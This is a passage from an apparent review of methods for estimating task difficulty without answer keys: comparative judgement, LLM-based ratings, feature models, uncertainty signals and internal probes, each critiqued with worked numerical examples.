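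Showing judges some real results can improve their estimates. In one Angoff study in the review, the correlation between the panel's estimates and the results rose from 0.34 to 0.66 after the judges saw how examinees had performed on the same questions. However, the judges could simply have moved their estimates towards the results they were shown. Tasks that nobody can grade have no such results to give judges.

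Experts may also underestimate a question's difficulty because they know the answer. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. This bias can be completely invisible in a correlation. If an expert overestimates the success rate on every question by 20 percentage points, the correlation with the real rates is the same as it would be without the bias. Kolesnikova and colleagues describe a 1952 study in which the judges put the questions in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.84, but were significantly wrong about how many examinees would succeed. Such judgements are good enough for arranging questions from easy to hard, but not for the company that wants to know whether its model has a 60% or a 30% chance of giving sound advice.

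### Comparisons and the Bradley–Terry model

Comparisons avoid part of this problem because they are not affected by a judge's general tendency to give high or low ratings. Suppose one lawyer rates the difficulty of two memoranda at 3 and 4 out of 10, and a colleague who tends to give higher ratings puts them at 7 and 8. Both would still say that the second memorandum is harder.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way of turning comparisons into a scale in 1927, and educational researchers now use the approach, which they call comparative judgement, to mark students' work. The usual statistical model is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each task $i$ a score $\beta_i$, and the probability that a judge calls task $i$ harder than task $j$ is

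$$P(i \text{ harder than } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i} + e^{\beta_j}} = \sigma(\beta_i - \beta_j)$$

This is the Rasch formula with a second task in place of the solver. Suppose judges compare memorandum A with B, and B with C. They call B harder than A in 75% of comparisons, or odds of 3 to 1, and C harder than B in 67%, or odds of 2 to 1. If we set A's score to 0, B's score is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10, and C's is 1.10 plus the logarithm of 2, or 1.79. The model then predicts odds of 6 to 1, a probability of 86%, that a judge will call C harder than A, although nobody has compared those two.

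The judges can test that prediction by comparing A with C. If only 55% choose C, no single scale fits all three results. Perhaps A is about tax and C about property, and the judges are weighing different things in each pair. With real data the fit is never exact, so a program finds the best-fitting scores, as it does for the Rasch model.

Like Rasch difficulties, the scores have an arbitrary zero. A more serious limitation is that the distance between two tasks on the scale depends on how consistently judges agree about which is harder, which can be very different from how much harder it is. For example, every judge would say that multiplying 1237 by 1923 and then adding one is harder than doing the multiplication alone, so the best-fitting gap between the two tasks is infinite, though almost everyone who can do one can do the other. Conversely, two open conjectures might differ enormously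 in difficulty but get the same score because judges are evenly divided about which is harder.

### LLM compare

Ballon and colleagues replaced the human judges with two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their method, LLM compare, a model reads two problems and names the more difficult one. They instructed the models not to solve either problem, and did not specify for whom the problem should be difficult. A program then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the answers.

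The problems came from three sources: 34 mathematics questions from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering colleges, 787 multiple-choice questions from Cambridge reading tests, and 1,876 algebra problems from mathematics competitions. The models compared all 561 possible pairs of entrance examination questions. Comparing all of the roughly 1.76 million pairs of algebra problems would have cost too much, so Ballon and colleagues ran a trial with a cheaper model, gpt-oss-120b, and found that 36 comparisons per problem gave nearly the same scores as 200. This made 33,768 comparisons, about 2% of the possible pairs. The reading questions needed 66 comparisons each. Ballon and colleagues acknowledge that the trial doesn't show that the same numbers are enough for o3 and Gemini.

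They then compared the scores with several other measures of difficulty. The correlations were as follows.

| Compared with | Problems | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human difficulty labels | 1,876 algebra | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Ratings by a language model | 1,876 algebra | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Ratings by a language model | 787 reading | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Examinees' results | 787 reading | 0.48 | 0.53 |
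| Examinees' results | 34 mathematics | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Whether a language model solved the problem | 1,876 algebra | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The abstract reports the correlation of at least 0.80 with human labels, but those labels are judgements, and people didn't make all of them. Some come from expert ratings on AoPS, an online forum for competition mathematics. Another model, GPT-4o, supplied the labels for competitions that the forum doesn't cover, using the forum's ratings as examples. The scores from LLM compare therefore agree well with other judgements, but much less well with how people did in the examinations.

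The correlation with models' own results is low partly because a right-or-wrong result can't correlate perfectly with a continuous score. If difficulties follow a bell curve, the correlation for a model that fails about one problem in six, as o3 did, could be at most about 0.67. But 0.24 is far below that, and Ballon and colleagues observe that the problems the models got wrong were not necessarily the ones they judged most difficult. This suggests that a model's judgements of difficulty are a poor guide to which problems it will fail.

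The method separates easy problems from very hard ones. When Ballon and colleagues mixed 50 problems from the lowest difficulty tier of the competition collection with 50 from the highest, the average scores of the two groups differed by 6.12 for o3 and 5.61 for Gemini, with little overlap. However, scores in the full set of 1,876 algebra problems spanned less than two units. The size of the unit evidently depends on how many comparisons the judges make and which problems they compare, probably because the fitting procedure pulls scores together when most pairs have not been compared. A one-unit gap in one batch therefore can't be treated as equal to a one-unit gap in another.

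### What the noise test can detect

Ballon and colleagues also tested how much occasional wrong judgements would affect the scores. They reversed a random 1% to 10% of the comparisons, refitted the scores, and compared them with the originals. With 10% reversed, the correlation between the new and original scores fell by less than 6%. Ratings and solve results degraded more when the researchers corrupted the same share of them.

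This is what one would expect from random errors. If a judge calls B harder than A 75% of the time, reversing a tenth of the judgements lowers this to 70%. Every preference becomes weaker, but none changes direction, and with dozens of comparisons per problem the noise mostly averages out. Each problem had only one rating, so errors in the ratings could not average out in the same way. Averaging 36 ratings of each problem might have been about as robust as the comparisons.

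The noise test does not detect systematic errors. If a model tends to call the longer problem harder, or the one with more unfamiliar notation, it will make the same mistake in most comparisons involving that problem, and adding comparisons will not correct it. The test compared each set of scores with the method's own original scores, so it would give the same reassuring result if those original scores were wrong.

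### Problems that nobody can solve

Ballon and colleagues claim that LLM compare is the only measure now suitable for problems that no person or model can solve. They classify measures of difficulty by who makes them and how, by whether they give continuous scores that adjust when new problems are added, and by whether they depend on known answers or on a particular model. They conclude that every existing measure fails at least one of these requirements, because all of them depend on known answers.

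The last point conflicts with their own procedure. They asked language models to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, and they didn't supply the answer. On the algebra problems, these ratings had a correlation of about 0.9 with LLM compare, so ratings also seem to be usable for unsolved problems. A panel of mathematicians could also compare unsolved problems without an answer key. LLM compare is still cheaper than the panel and gives finer distinctions than a ten-point scale.

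None of the tests checked whether the scores are accurate for unsolved problems. All of the problems had known answers, and o3 solved 83.5% of the algebra problems when it attempted them. A judge that can solve a problem may recognise the method and count the steps, even when told not to work them out, but this is impossible when nobody knows the solution.

A judge might rely on a problem's history to rate its difficulty. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is shorter than most competition problems, and a child can understand it. A language model would still very likely call it harder than a competition problem, because its training data contain many descriptions of the conjecture as a famous unsolved problem. The model would be right, but its judgement would be based on a history of failed attempts, which a newly generated problem doesn't have.

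Ballon and colleagues also cite the agreement between their two judges as evidence that the method doesn't depend on a particular model. Some of their plots sort each model's scores from lowest to highest and pair them by rank, so they would look just as good if the two models had given the same scores to different problems. The scatter plots are better evidence, and they suggest that the models agree on the two larger sets. But agreement doesn't show that either model is right, since Kim and colleagues found that models often share mistakes.

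Errors would matter more if, as Ballon and colleagues suggest, the scores were used to pick the hardest problems from a large generated set. Selecting the highest scores favours problems that the judge overrated as well as those that are hard. A problem with a contradiction in its wording might also look very hard. The researchers accept that it isn't straightforward to verify that a problem is beyond current solvers.

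### Comparisons against examinees' results

Newer studies compare models' judgements with the results of many examinees, a more demanding test than agreement with labels. Kolesnikova and colleagues used mathematics exercises for Dutch primary-school children, whose answers on a learning website in 2017 and 2018 had been used to estimate each exercise's difficulty. They took 60 exercises from each of six areas, such as subtraction and word problems, and treated them as if they were new. Three language models, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen, judged how difficult the exercises were. The models were given the children's school year and the time limit, but not the correct answers.

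The models judged difficulty much better when they compared every possible pair (average rank correlation with the real difficulties of 0.73) than when they estimated the proportion of children who would succeed (0.49). The correlations were highest for arithmetic, at about 0.84 for comparisons in addition and subtraction, and lower for word problems, at 0.62.

Much of this difference may be due to rounding. The models gave their estimates to one decimal place, so 60 exercises had to share eleven possible values and many of them tied. Kolesnikova and colleagues tried to avoid these ties by averaging the possible estimates, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a model gives "0.5" a probability of 60% and "0.6" a probability of 40%, its estimate becomes 0.54 instead of 0.5. This raised the correlation for ratings from 0.49 to 0.63. Adding two example exercises with known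 results raised it further, to 0.67, while comparisons under the same conditions reached 0.72. A developer who can't run 1,770 comparisons for 60 tasks could therefore get most of the benefit from 60 ratings, provided that the model's probabilities are available.

Medical examinations have proved harder to judge. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 retired questions from the USMLE, the licensing examination for American doctors, and 528 from the PANCE, the equivalent for physician assistants. Six open-weight models compared each question with at least 40 others. The researchers presented each pair twice, once in each order, and counted it as a draw if the model's two judgements differed.

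The best judge, Google's Gemma 4 31B, picked the harder question in about 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the two questions were very different in difficulty, it was right more than 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry scores computed from these choices had rank correlations of 0.42 and 0.44 with the real difficulties on the two examinations. The correlations for its ratings were somewhat lower, at 0.35 and 0.41.

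This last result helps explain why the correlations differ so much between studies. The competition problems in LLM compare range from easy exercises to olympiad questions, so a judge can do well by noticing large differences. Strict rules remove unnecessary detail, misleading wording and accidental clues from medical questions, which leaves a judge with fewer signs of how hard they are. A professional task such as the memorandum probably falls in between.

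The medical study also shows that a model can judge difficulty consistently without being accurate. An older model, Gemma 3 27B, gave the same answer in both orders for about 82% of pairs, roughly as often as the best judge. But it picked the harder of two PANCE questions only 53% of the time. Its rank correlation with the real difficulties was 0.06 with five comparisons per question and did not improve with 40.

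Better judges also gained little after 10 to 15 comparisons, which gave them about 95% of the correlation they reached after 40. Reviews of comparative judgement by people report a similar number of comparisons, but for reliability, meaning how consistent the scores would be across different sets of comparisons. Someone judging uncheckable tasks can measure reliability but not accuracy, and Gemma 3's results suggest that reliability is not a safe sign of accuracy.

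In all of these studies, the judges knew the answers or could work them out. The judges of the medical questions saw the correct answers. Kolesnikova and colleagues withheld the answers, but a modern language model can do primary-school arithmetic without help. The correlations therefore describe judges who could see what a solution involved, and nobody can do that for the conjecture or the forecast for 2050.

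### Strong models rate questions as too easy

*What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026), a companion study of the same two examinations, found something like the curse of knowledge in language models. Twelve models rated each question from 0 (the easiest in the examination) to 100 (the hardest). The researchers told the models that the questions were spread evenly along the scale, so the average rating should have been about 50. The table shows four of the models.

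| Model | Average rating, USMLE | Rank correlation, USMLE | Average rating, PANCE | Rank correlation, PANCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 25 | 0.44 | 20 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 0.39 | 12 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53 | 0.16 | 47 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 0.13 | 40 | 0.32 |

The strongest models were the most accurate at ranking the questions by difficulty, but they rated them as far too easy. GPT-5.6 Sol rated no PANCE question above 58, although about two fifths of the questions should have been above 60. Two weaker models had average ratings much closer to 50 but were worse at identifying which questions were hard. An average near 50 therefore doesn't show that a model rates difficulty accurately, since a model could get that average by rating at random.

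A likely reason is that much of the difficulty of these questions comes from facts the examinee may not know. One PANCE question lists several conditions in a patient's history and asks which rules out a copper contraceptive device. The answer is Wilson disease, a disorder in which copper builds up in the body. Anyone who knows this fact can answer with almost no further reasoning, and nothing in the question's text indicates that few students know it.

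Xiong and colleagues tried to correct the ratings by giving the models a guide to what made questions hard, which Claude Opus 5 had written after reading several hundred questions with their real difficulties. The guide mostly changed how the models used the scale. With it, Claude Opus 5's average rating rose from 25 to 39 on the USMLE and from 20 to 26 on the PANCE, but its ordering of the questions didn't improve. The other four commercial models ordered the questions less accurately than before on both examinations.

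Telling a model to imagine a weaker examinee doesn't reliably help either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li and colleagues (2026) told more than 20 models to answer as examinees of low, average or high ability. According to the summary by Xiong and colleagues, the models' scores did not consistently match the assigned ability levels, and the most capable models were particularly unable to perform below their own ability. An Angoff panel relies on its members to imagine a borderline candidate, so this is a serious weakness in a model that replaces them.

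Different models also set different boundaries between levels of difficulty. In *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment*, Ehara had two models assign the same 10,004 English sentences to the six levels that language schools use, from A1 for beginners to C2. Qwen3 put 436 sentences in the top two levels, while gpt-oss-120b put 30 there. As with essay marking, using different models to rate two sets of tasks could make one set look harder when it isn't.

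Using the same model for both sets removes that error, but the model may still underrate one kind of task more than the other. A model that knows a lot of law but has little experience of what clients do with advice might underrate the difficulty of a legal examination question and the memorandum by different amounts. Researchers can measure the shift for examination questions from the results and subtract it, but they can't do this for the memorandum until somebody grades a sample.

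### Completion times estimated by models

A model can also judge difficulty in units of time, by estimating how long a task would take a person. Liu and colleagues tried this as an alternative to their own method of converting fitted difficulty into minutes. They gave Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 the full description of each task, some background, and examples of tasks with their completion times, and asked how many minutes an expert would need.

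On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates covered too narrow a range and hardly separated the tasks that take people an hour from those that take much longer. On the Cybench security challenges, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times.

Both comparisons have weaknesses, because the SWE-bench bands are estimates and the Cybench times are those of the fastest solvers. The models had to estimate the time an ordinary expert would need, which would be longer, so their long estimates for Cybench are probably less mistaken than they look.

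Estimates of task length that are too close together would make long tasks look safer to delegate than they are. Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of one hour, and its odds of success halve each time the length of a task doubles. It should succeed 80% of the time on a 15-minute task and 20% of the time on a four-hour one. If a second model estimates that these tasks take 30 minutes and two hours, the predicted success rates become 67% and 33%. The estimates are in the right order and correct on average (on a logarithmic scale), but they overstate the chance of success on the long task by 13 percentage points.

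Anthropic has applied the idea to work that mostly has no answer key. In research from November 2025 and in its Economic Index of January 2026, its model Claude reads real conversations and estimates how long the work would have taken a person and whether the work succeeded. Anthropic has compared Claude's time estimates with recorded times. This comparison can show how well Claude estimates time, but not whether the answer in a conversation was correct.

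When one model estimates both how long a task takes and whether the answer succeeds, a single oversight can affect both estimates. Suppose 100 legal memoranda would each take a lawyer four hours, and 50 of them are sound. Forty of the unsound ones omit a precedent that the judging model also misses. Without the precedent the problem appears simpler, so the model estimates those 40 at two hours each and marks them as successes. It judges the other 60 correctly, as four-hour tasks with 50 successes and 10 failures.

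All 100 memoranda needed the same time, and the true success rate was 50%. The results, however, would show a success rate of 100% on two-hour tasks and 83% on four-hour tasks, which looks like the familiar pattern of success falling as tasks get longer. All the supposed two-hour successes were failures. Checking the times against a lawyer's records would reveal that the 40 two-hour estimates were too short, but finding that the advice was wrong would require grading it.

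Using one model for the times and another for success would break the connection if the two models missed different things, but the results would be the same as before if both missed the same precedent.

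## Predicting difficulty from the task and from a model's signals

Without grading a task, researchers can still count its steps, measure the length of its text, or record how much a model's answers to it vary. If such properties correlate with difficulty among graded tasks, they might also predict the difficulty of ungraded ones. To make these predictions, researchers first estimate difficulties for a set of graded tasks, usually with item response theory, and then fit a formula that predicts those difficulties from the properties.

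### Adding up the features of a task

The classic version is the linear logistic test model, which the Austrian psychologist Gerhard Fischer published in 1973. It keeps the Rasch model but replaces each task's separate difficulty with a sum:

$$b = c + \sum_k w_k q_k$$

Here $q_k$ is how much of feature $k$ the task has, $w_k$ is how much difficulty each unit of that feature adds, and $c$ is a constant that sets the scale's zero point. In *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning*, $q_k$ is the number of times the solver must use a particular mental operation. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* applies the model to puzzles in which people continue a series of numbers, with features such as the type of arithmetic and the presence of fractions.

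Suppose a law school has graded three examination questions and fitted their difficulties.

| Question | Statutes to apply | Conflicts between statutes | Fitted difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1.0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.8 |

B has one more statute than A and is 0.6 harder, so each statute adds 0.6. C differs from B only in having a conflict, which adds 1.2. Question A then gives $c = -1.0 - 0.6 = -1.6$. An ungraded memorandum with four statutes and one conflict has a predicted difficulty of −1.6 + 4 × 0.6 + 1.2 = 2.0. A lawyer with an ability of 1 would have a 27% chance of giving sound advice.

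This prediction assumes that the third and fourth statutes each add as much difficulty as the second, although no graded question had more than two. It also assumes that a conflict among four statutes is no harder than a conflict between two. If the client left out important facts but every examination question supplied them all, the graded questions can't be used to estimate how much difficulty the missing facts add, and the formula in effect gives them a weight of zero.

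Three questions will always fit three unknowns perfectly, so a real application needs many more tasks than features. Even then, a good fit can be due to chance. Baghaei and Hohensinn (2017), in *A Method of Q-Matrix Validation for the Linear Logistic Test Model*, re-examined a 17-question reading test for which experts had listed five mental processes. Difficulties rebuilt from those processes correlated at 0.72 with the Rasch difficulties. They then repeated the analysis with 1,000 random tables of features in place of the experts' table. The random tables gave an average correlation of about 0.54, and more than one in twenty gave a higher correlation than the experts' table. The average is roughly what chance predicts, since an ordinary regression with five meaningless features and 17 questions explains 5/16 of the variation on average, a correlation of about 0.56. The experts' table did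 better on a 23-question listening test, with a correlation of 0.85 against about 0.50 for random tables.

The usual statistical test compares Fischer's model with the Rasch model and almost always rejects Fischer's, because a few features rarely account for all the differences in difficulty. Baghaei and Hohensinn report that Fischer's model is likely to fit well only when someone designed the test questions around a list of mental operations. Few uncheckable tasks were designed this way.

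### Predictions from text and task materials

Newer versions use a language model to supply the features. One source is an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, with similar texts getting similar lists. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) reports that Truong and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear formula that predicts a question's difficulty from its embedding. The formula is Fischer's sum with thousands of unnamed features. Truong and colleagues could use it to predict how models would do on questions that no model had yet answered.

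Ge and colleagues adapted the method to software tasks for AI agents. Besides embeddings, they used 15 ratings by language models of properties such as how complex the required change is and how easily someone could verify it. For a benchmark task, the models that supply these features can use the grading tests and a reference solution as well as the task description. Uncheckable tasks usually have neither tests nor a reference solution.

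The table shows how much this extra material helped when Ge and colleagues used ratings to predict results on new tasks from a familiar benchmark. SWE-bench Pro is a harder benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, GSO tasks involve making programs run faster, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks involve working at the command line. Each figure is an AUC, the probability that the predictor gave a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen failed one, so guessing scores 0.5.

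| Benchmark | Agent's average success only | Description and project files | Tests and solution as well | Difficulty fitted to all results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.797 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.713 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

On GSO, predictions that used the task description and project files were no more accurate than predictions based on each agent's ability alone. All of the improvement came from the tests and the solution, which added almost nothing on Terminal-Bench. Someone with an uncheckable task therefore can't tell in advance how much accuracy they lose by not having a solution.

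Predictions for an unseen benchmark were worse. When Ge and colleagues trained on three benchmarks and tested on the fourth, the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO. Predicting from the agents' average success alone gave 0.571 and 0.637. They recommend treating such predictions as a coarse first estimate.

### Why a high AUC can be misleading

Krsteski and Meyer explain why most scores in the first column of the table are above 0.7, even though that column contains no information about individual tasks. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and a weak one at 20%, and a predictor assigns every task the same difficulty, so it always gives the strong agent the better chance. In a random pair of one success and one failure, the success comes from the strong agent 80% of the time and the failure comes from the weak agent 80% of the time, so the predictor ranks the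 pair correctly in 64% of cases. In another 32%, both attempts come from the same agent, and these ties count as half, so the AUC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

On their own data, guessing the same difficulty for every task gave an AUC of 0.715. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, even though this doesn't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark. The fitted difficulties gave 0.937. An AUC of 0.8 may therefore reflect a good predictor of difficulty or just agents that vary widely in ability, so only the improvement over a constant guess is informative.

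Krsteski and Meyer therefore used the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty. Their data covered 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, attempted by 497 agents. They tested each set of features twice, once with similar tasks in the training data and once on a benchmark left out of that data.

| Features | Similar tasks in training | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the task's text | 0.086 | 0.101 |
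| Embeddings | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Token entropy | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features together | 0.399 | 0.225 |

These correlations are low. In an additional run with a slightly different set-up, the full set of features did somewhat better. The correlation was 0.454 when similar tasks were in training, which corresponds to picking the harder of two tasks from the same benchmark about 68% of the time. On unseen benchmarks it was 0.277, which corresponds to about 60%. The results also varied so much between unseen benchmarks (standard deviation 0.26) that the predictions were probably useless on some of them.

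Predicting difficulty is attractive because it uses far fewer tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) than attempting each task repeatedly. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that predicting the difficulty of 100 tasks uses about 4 million tokens, while ten attempts at each task would use 100 million.

These predictions are also harder to use for comparing different kinds of work because Krsteski and Meyer rescaled the difficulties so that every benchmark had the same average and spread. A prediction of +1 means that a task is harder than most others in its own benchmark. A memorandum with a score of +1 could still be easier than a programming task with a score of 0. The rank correlation of 0.225 isn't evidence about such comparisons, because the predictor was never tested on them.

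Krsteski and Meyer also suggest using the gap between fitted and predicted difficulty to find faulty tasks. The predictor gave both SWE-bench tasks from OpenAI's audit a score of 0.05, which is almost exactly average, but agents usually failed the one with missing information and usually solved the one that models had probably seen in training. The gaps were therefore in the expected directions. But because the rank correlation is only about 0.4, many sound tasks must have large gaps too. An ungraded task has no fitted difficulty to compare with the prediction, so it has no gap to inspect.

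### Demand scales

Researchers can decide in advance which abilities matter and have a model rate how much of each a task requires, instead of leaving the features to an embedding. The main example is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. As *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes it, a language model rates each task against a set of written rubrics, giving one value per rubric. These values form a profile of the thinking and knowledge that a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly.

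Rating a task against a rubric comes closer than any other measure to the philosophers' notion of demand, because a rater can assign the levels without anyone attempting the task. The levels are also defined by the rubric's wording rather than by comparison with other tasks in the batch, which avoids the problem with Krsteski and Meyer's rescaled scores. Unlike a single number, a profile can also show that which of two tasks is harder depends on the model. Suppose the memorandum needs level 4 knowledge and level 2 reasoning, while the competition problem needs level 1 knowledge and level 5 reasoning. A model with level 5 knowledge and level 3 reasoning should manage the memorandum and fail the problem, while a model with level 3 knowledge and level 5 reasoning should find the problem easier.

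To predict a model's chance of success from a profile, Zhou and colleagues train a predictor, which they call an assessor, on the model's successes and failures on graded tasks. The assessor might give too much or too little weight to knowledge when the task is a memorandum, and nobody could tell without grading some memoranda.

The ratings may also be wrong, and written guidance doesn't necessarily help, as Xiong and colleagues found with medical questions. Rating an unsolved problem is even harder, since nobody knows what a competent solver would need.

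### Entropy and repeated answers

Researchers have also tried to predict difficulty from how uncertain a model seems to be. These signals look promising for tasks whose answers cannot be graded, because a model can still attempt them. But a model may be certain and wrong, which would make a hard task look easy. For example, suppose a small language model always answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, with no sign of doubt. The capital is Canberra, so the question is very hard for this model in the sense that it never answers correctly.

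Token entropy, the best single type of feature in Krsteski and Meyer's study, comes from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible next tokens at each point in a text. If those probabilities are $p(v)$, the entropy at that point is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely and 0.06 when one has a 99% probability and the other 1%. Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write some reasoning about each task. They then used a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to calculate the entropy along that text, and summarised it by its average, its spread and how it changed from beginning to end.

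This measures how well one model can predict another model's reasoning, which is quite different from the difficulty of the task or the uncertainty of the agents that attempted it. A fluent but wrong explanation of why Australia's capital is Sydney would probably have low entropy and make the question look easy. Entropy is also high wherever a sentence has many equally good continuations, even if the task is trivial.

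A more direct approach is to ask a model the same question several times. In *Are You Doubtful?*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim had nine language models answer each multiple-choice question ten times, with the options shuffled each time. They recorded how often each model chose the correct option and the average probability it gave that option. Then they trained a program to predict the share of students who had answered each question correctly.

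The questions came from a first-year psychology course, the American medical licensing examination and the Cambridge reading tests. The table gives the typical error in the predicted share of correct answers, so lower is better. (The medical figures are on a transformed scale, so they can't be compared with the others.)

| Questions | Same guess for every question | Models' uncertainty | Uncertainty and text |
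|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 0.167 | 0.146 | 0.136 |
| Medicine | 0.311 | 0.303 | 0.286 |
| Reading | 0.183 | 0.175 | 0.165 |

The models' uncertainty gives some information about what students find hard, but not much. Zotos and colleagues acknowledge that the method works only when a model can answer the questions but is not completely confident, so they expect it to fail on exams for younger children, which even small models can answer easily.

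The more serious limitation is that both of their signals use the correct option. In the Sydney example, the model chooses the correct answer in none of its ten attempts, so the question rightly looks hard. Without the answer key, one can only count how often the model's answers agree. All ten do, so the same question looks as easy as possible. When a model is consistently wrong, the signal available for uncheckable tasks therefore gives the opposite result from the one Zotos and colleagues validated, and these are the cases where a warning would be most useful.

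To count agreement among ten drafts of a memorandum, someone has to decide which claims mean the same thing, as when comparing lawyers' memoranda.

### Plausible wrong answers

Questions may also be hard because the wrong answers are tempting. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, turned this idea into a measure. A language model lists up to 20 wrong answers to a question and scores the plausibility of each from 0 to 100. After reducing the scores of answers with popular Wikipedia pages, Mozafari and colleagues divide each score by the total, so that the scores add up to 1, and calculate

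$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 N}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of wrong answer $i$ and $N$ is the number of wrong answers. The result is 1 if all the wrong answers are equally plausible and close to 0 if a single one stands out.

They tested the measure on 2,000 questions from each of four collections, mostly general-knowledge questions and questions that require combining several facts. They split each collection into an easier and a harder half and compared how well ten models did on each. The gap between the halves was 0.75 to 1.09 times the spread in accuracy among the models. When the model that lists wrong answers wasn't given the correct answer, it could include the right one by mistake, and the gap fell to 0.51 to 0.83. Asking the same model to rate the difficulty gave a smaller gap, at most 0.46.

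They also report rank correlations as strong as −0.96 between difficulty and the number of models that answered correctly. But they calculated these from group averages, with questions grouped by how many models answered them correctly. Averaging removes most of the scatter, so the prediction for a single question would be much less reliable.

This measure fails on the Sydney question even when the correct answer is available. Suppose the model scores Sydney at 95, Melbourne at 3, and Perth and Brisbane at 1 each. Ignoring the adjustment for popularity, the difficulty is 0.18, which counts as easy. The question is hard for this model because one wrong answer is very tempting, but the formula treats a single standout as a sign of an easy question. The formula also ignores how plausible the answers are overall. Four absurd answers scored 1 each get the maximum difficulty, and so do four excellent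 answers scored 90 each.

Mozafari and colleagues say that their measure suits questions with a short list of answers, including yes-or-no questions. But a true-or-false verdict on Goldbach's conjecture has only one wrong answer, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. If the model instead scores both verdicts, giving 95 to "true" and 5 to "false", the difficulty is 0.29. As with the panel of judges and the consensus model, a widely shared expectation makes the conjecture look easy.

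### Probes inside a model

The remaining signal comes from inside the model. When a language model processes a question, it produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to predict something of interest. It has the same form as Fischer's formula, with activations as the features.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models to predict difficulty from the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. They took the problems and their difficulties from Ding and colleagues. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with difficulty for people on competition mathematics problems, and 0.81 on competitive programming problems. For arithmetic word problems, whose difficulties came from other language models'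 results, the best correlation was 0.58.

These numbers are far higher than Krsteski and Meyer's 0.399, but the tests were easier. The mathematics problems come from contests of very different levels, so a probe could do well by recognising which contest each problem came from. Similarly, Krsteski and Meyer obtained a rank correlation of 0.519 with unscaled difficulties by assigning every task the average difficulty of its benchmark. Lugoloobi and Russell also report the best result from many layers and positions in each model, which will have raised their figures slightly.

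They conclude from the lower correlation for word problems that models represent human difficulty better than difficulty for other models. This may be right, but the word problems are at primary-school level and probably vary less in difficulty, which would lower the correlation whether the labels came from people or models. Better evidence comes from a small mathematics model that they followed through further training. As the model improved, its activations predicted human difficulty better and difficulty for other models worse. If this holds generally, a probe trained on exam results would be better at predicting which tasks people will fail than which tasks the model itself will fail.

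Unlike the other signals, a probe can measure something other than the model's uncertainty. Its weights depend on the difficulties used in training, so if the training questions included many that people got wrong while feeling confident, it might learn to recognise such questions. If they included none, the probe would probably rate the Sydney question as easy as any other question about capitals.

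There is little evidence from other collections of problems. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a probe on olympiad-style mathematics and applied it to primary-school word problems. The probe correctly rated the word problems as easier. But almost any measure can distinguish olympiad problems from primary-school arithmetic, and both collections have answers that a program can check.

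### Training only on tasks that someone can grade

All of these predictors learn from tasks with known results, which are only some of the tasks even within one subject. When Ding and colleagues assembled their competition problems, they left out proofs and any problem whose answer couldn't be written in a unique form. They took only programming contest problems with extensive tests and only chess puzzles that a single move solves. The correlation of 0.88 therefore applies to mathematics problems with short, definite answers, and it doesn't show how well the probe would rank proofs.

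The selection can hide an error completely. Suppose being uncheckable adds 1 to a task's difficulty, perhaps because the solver can't test ideas along the way. In Fischer's formula this would be a feature with $q = 1$ for uncheckable tasks and $q = 0$ for checkable ones. Every task in the training data has $q = 0$, so the data contain no information about the feature's weight, and adding more graded tasks wouldn't help. A memorandum with a predicted difficulty of 1 would have an actual difficulty of 2, and a solver with an ability of 1 would succeed 27% of the time instead of 50%.

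One of Ge and colleagues' ratings measures how easily someone could verify an answer. It may help a little in predicting the difficulty of ungradable tasks, because it varies among graded ones. If difficulty rises steadily as verification gets harder, one could extrapolate to tasks where verification is impossible. But all of their tasks have automatic tests, so the extrapolation would reach far beyond the data.

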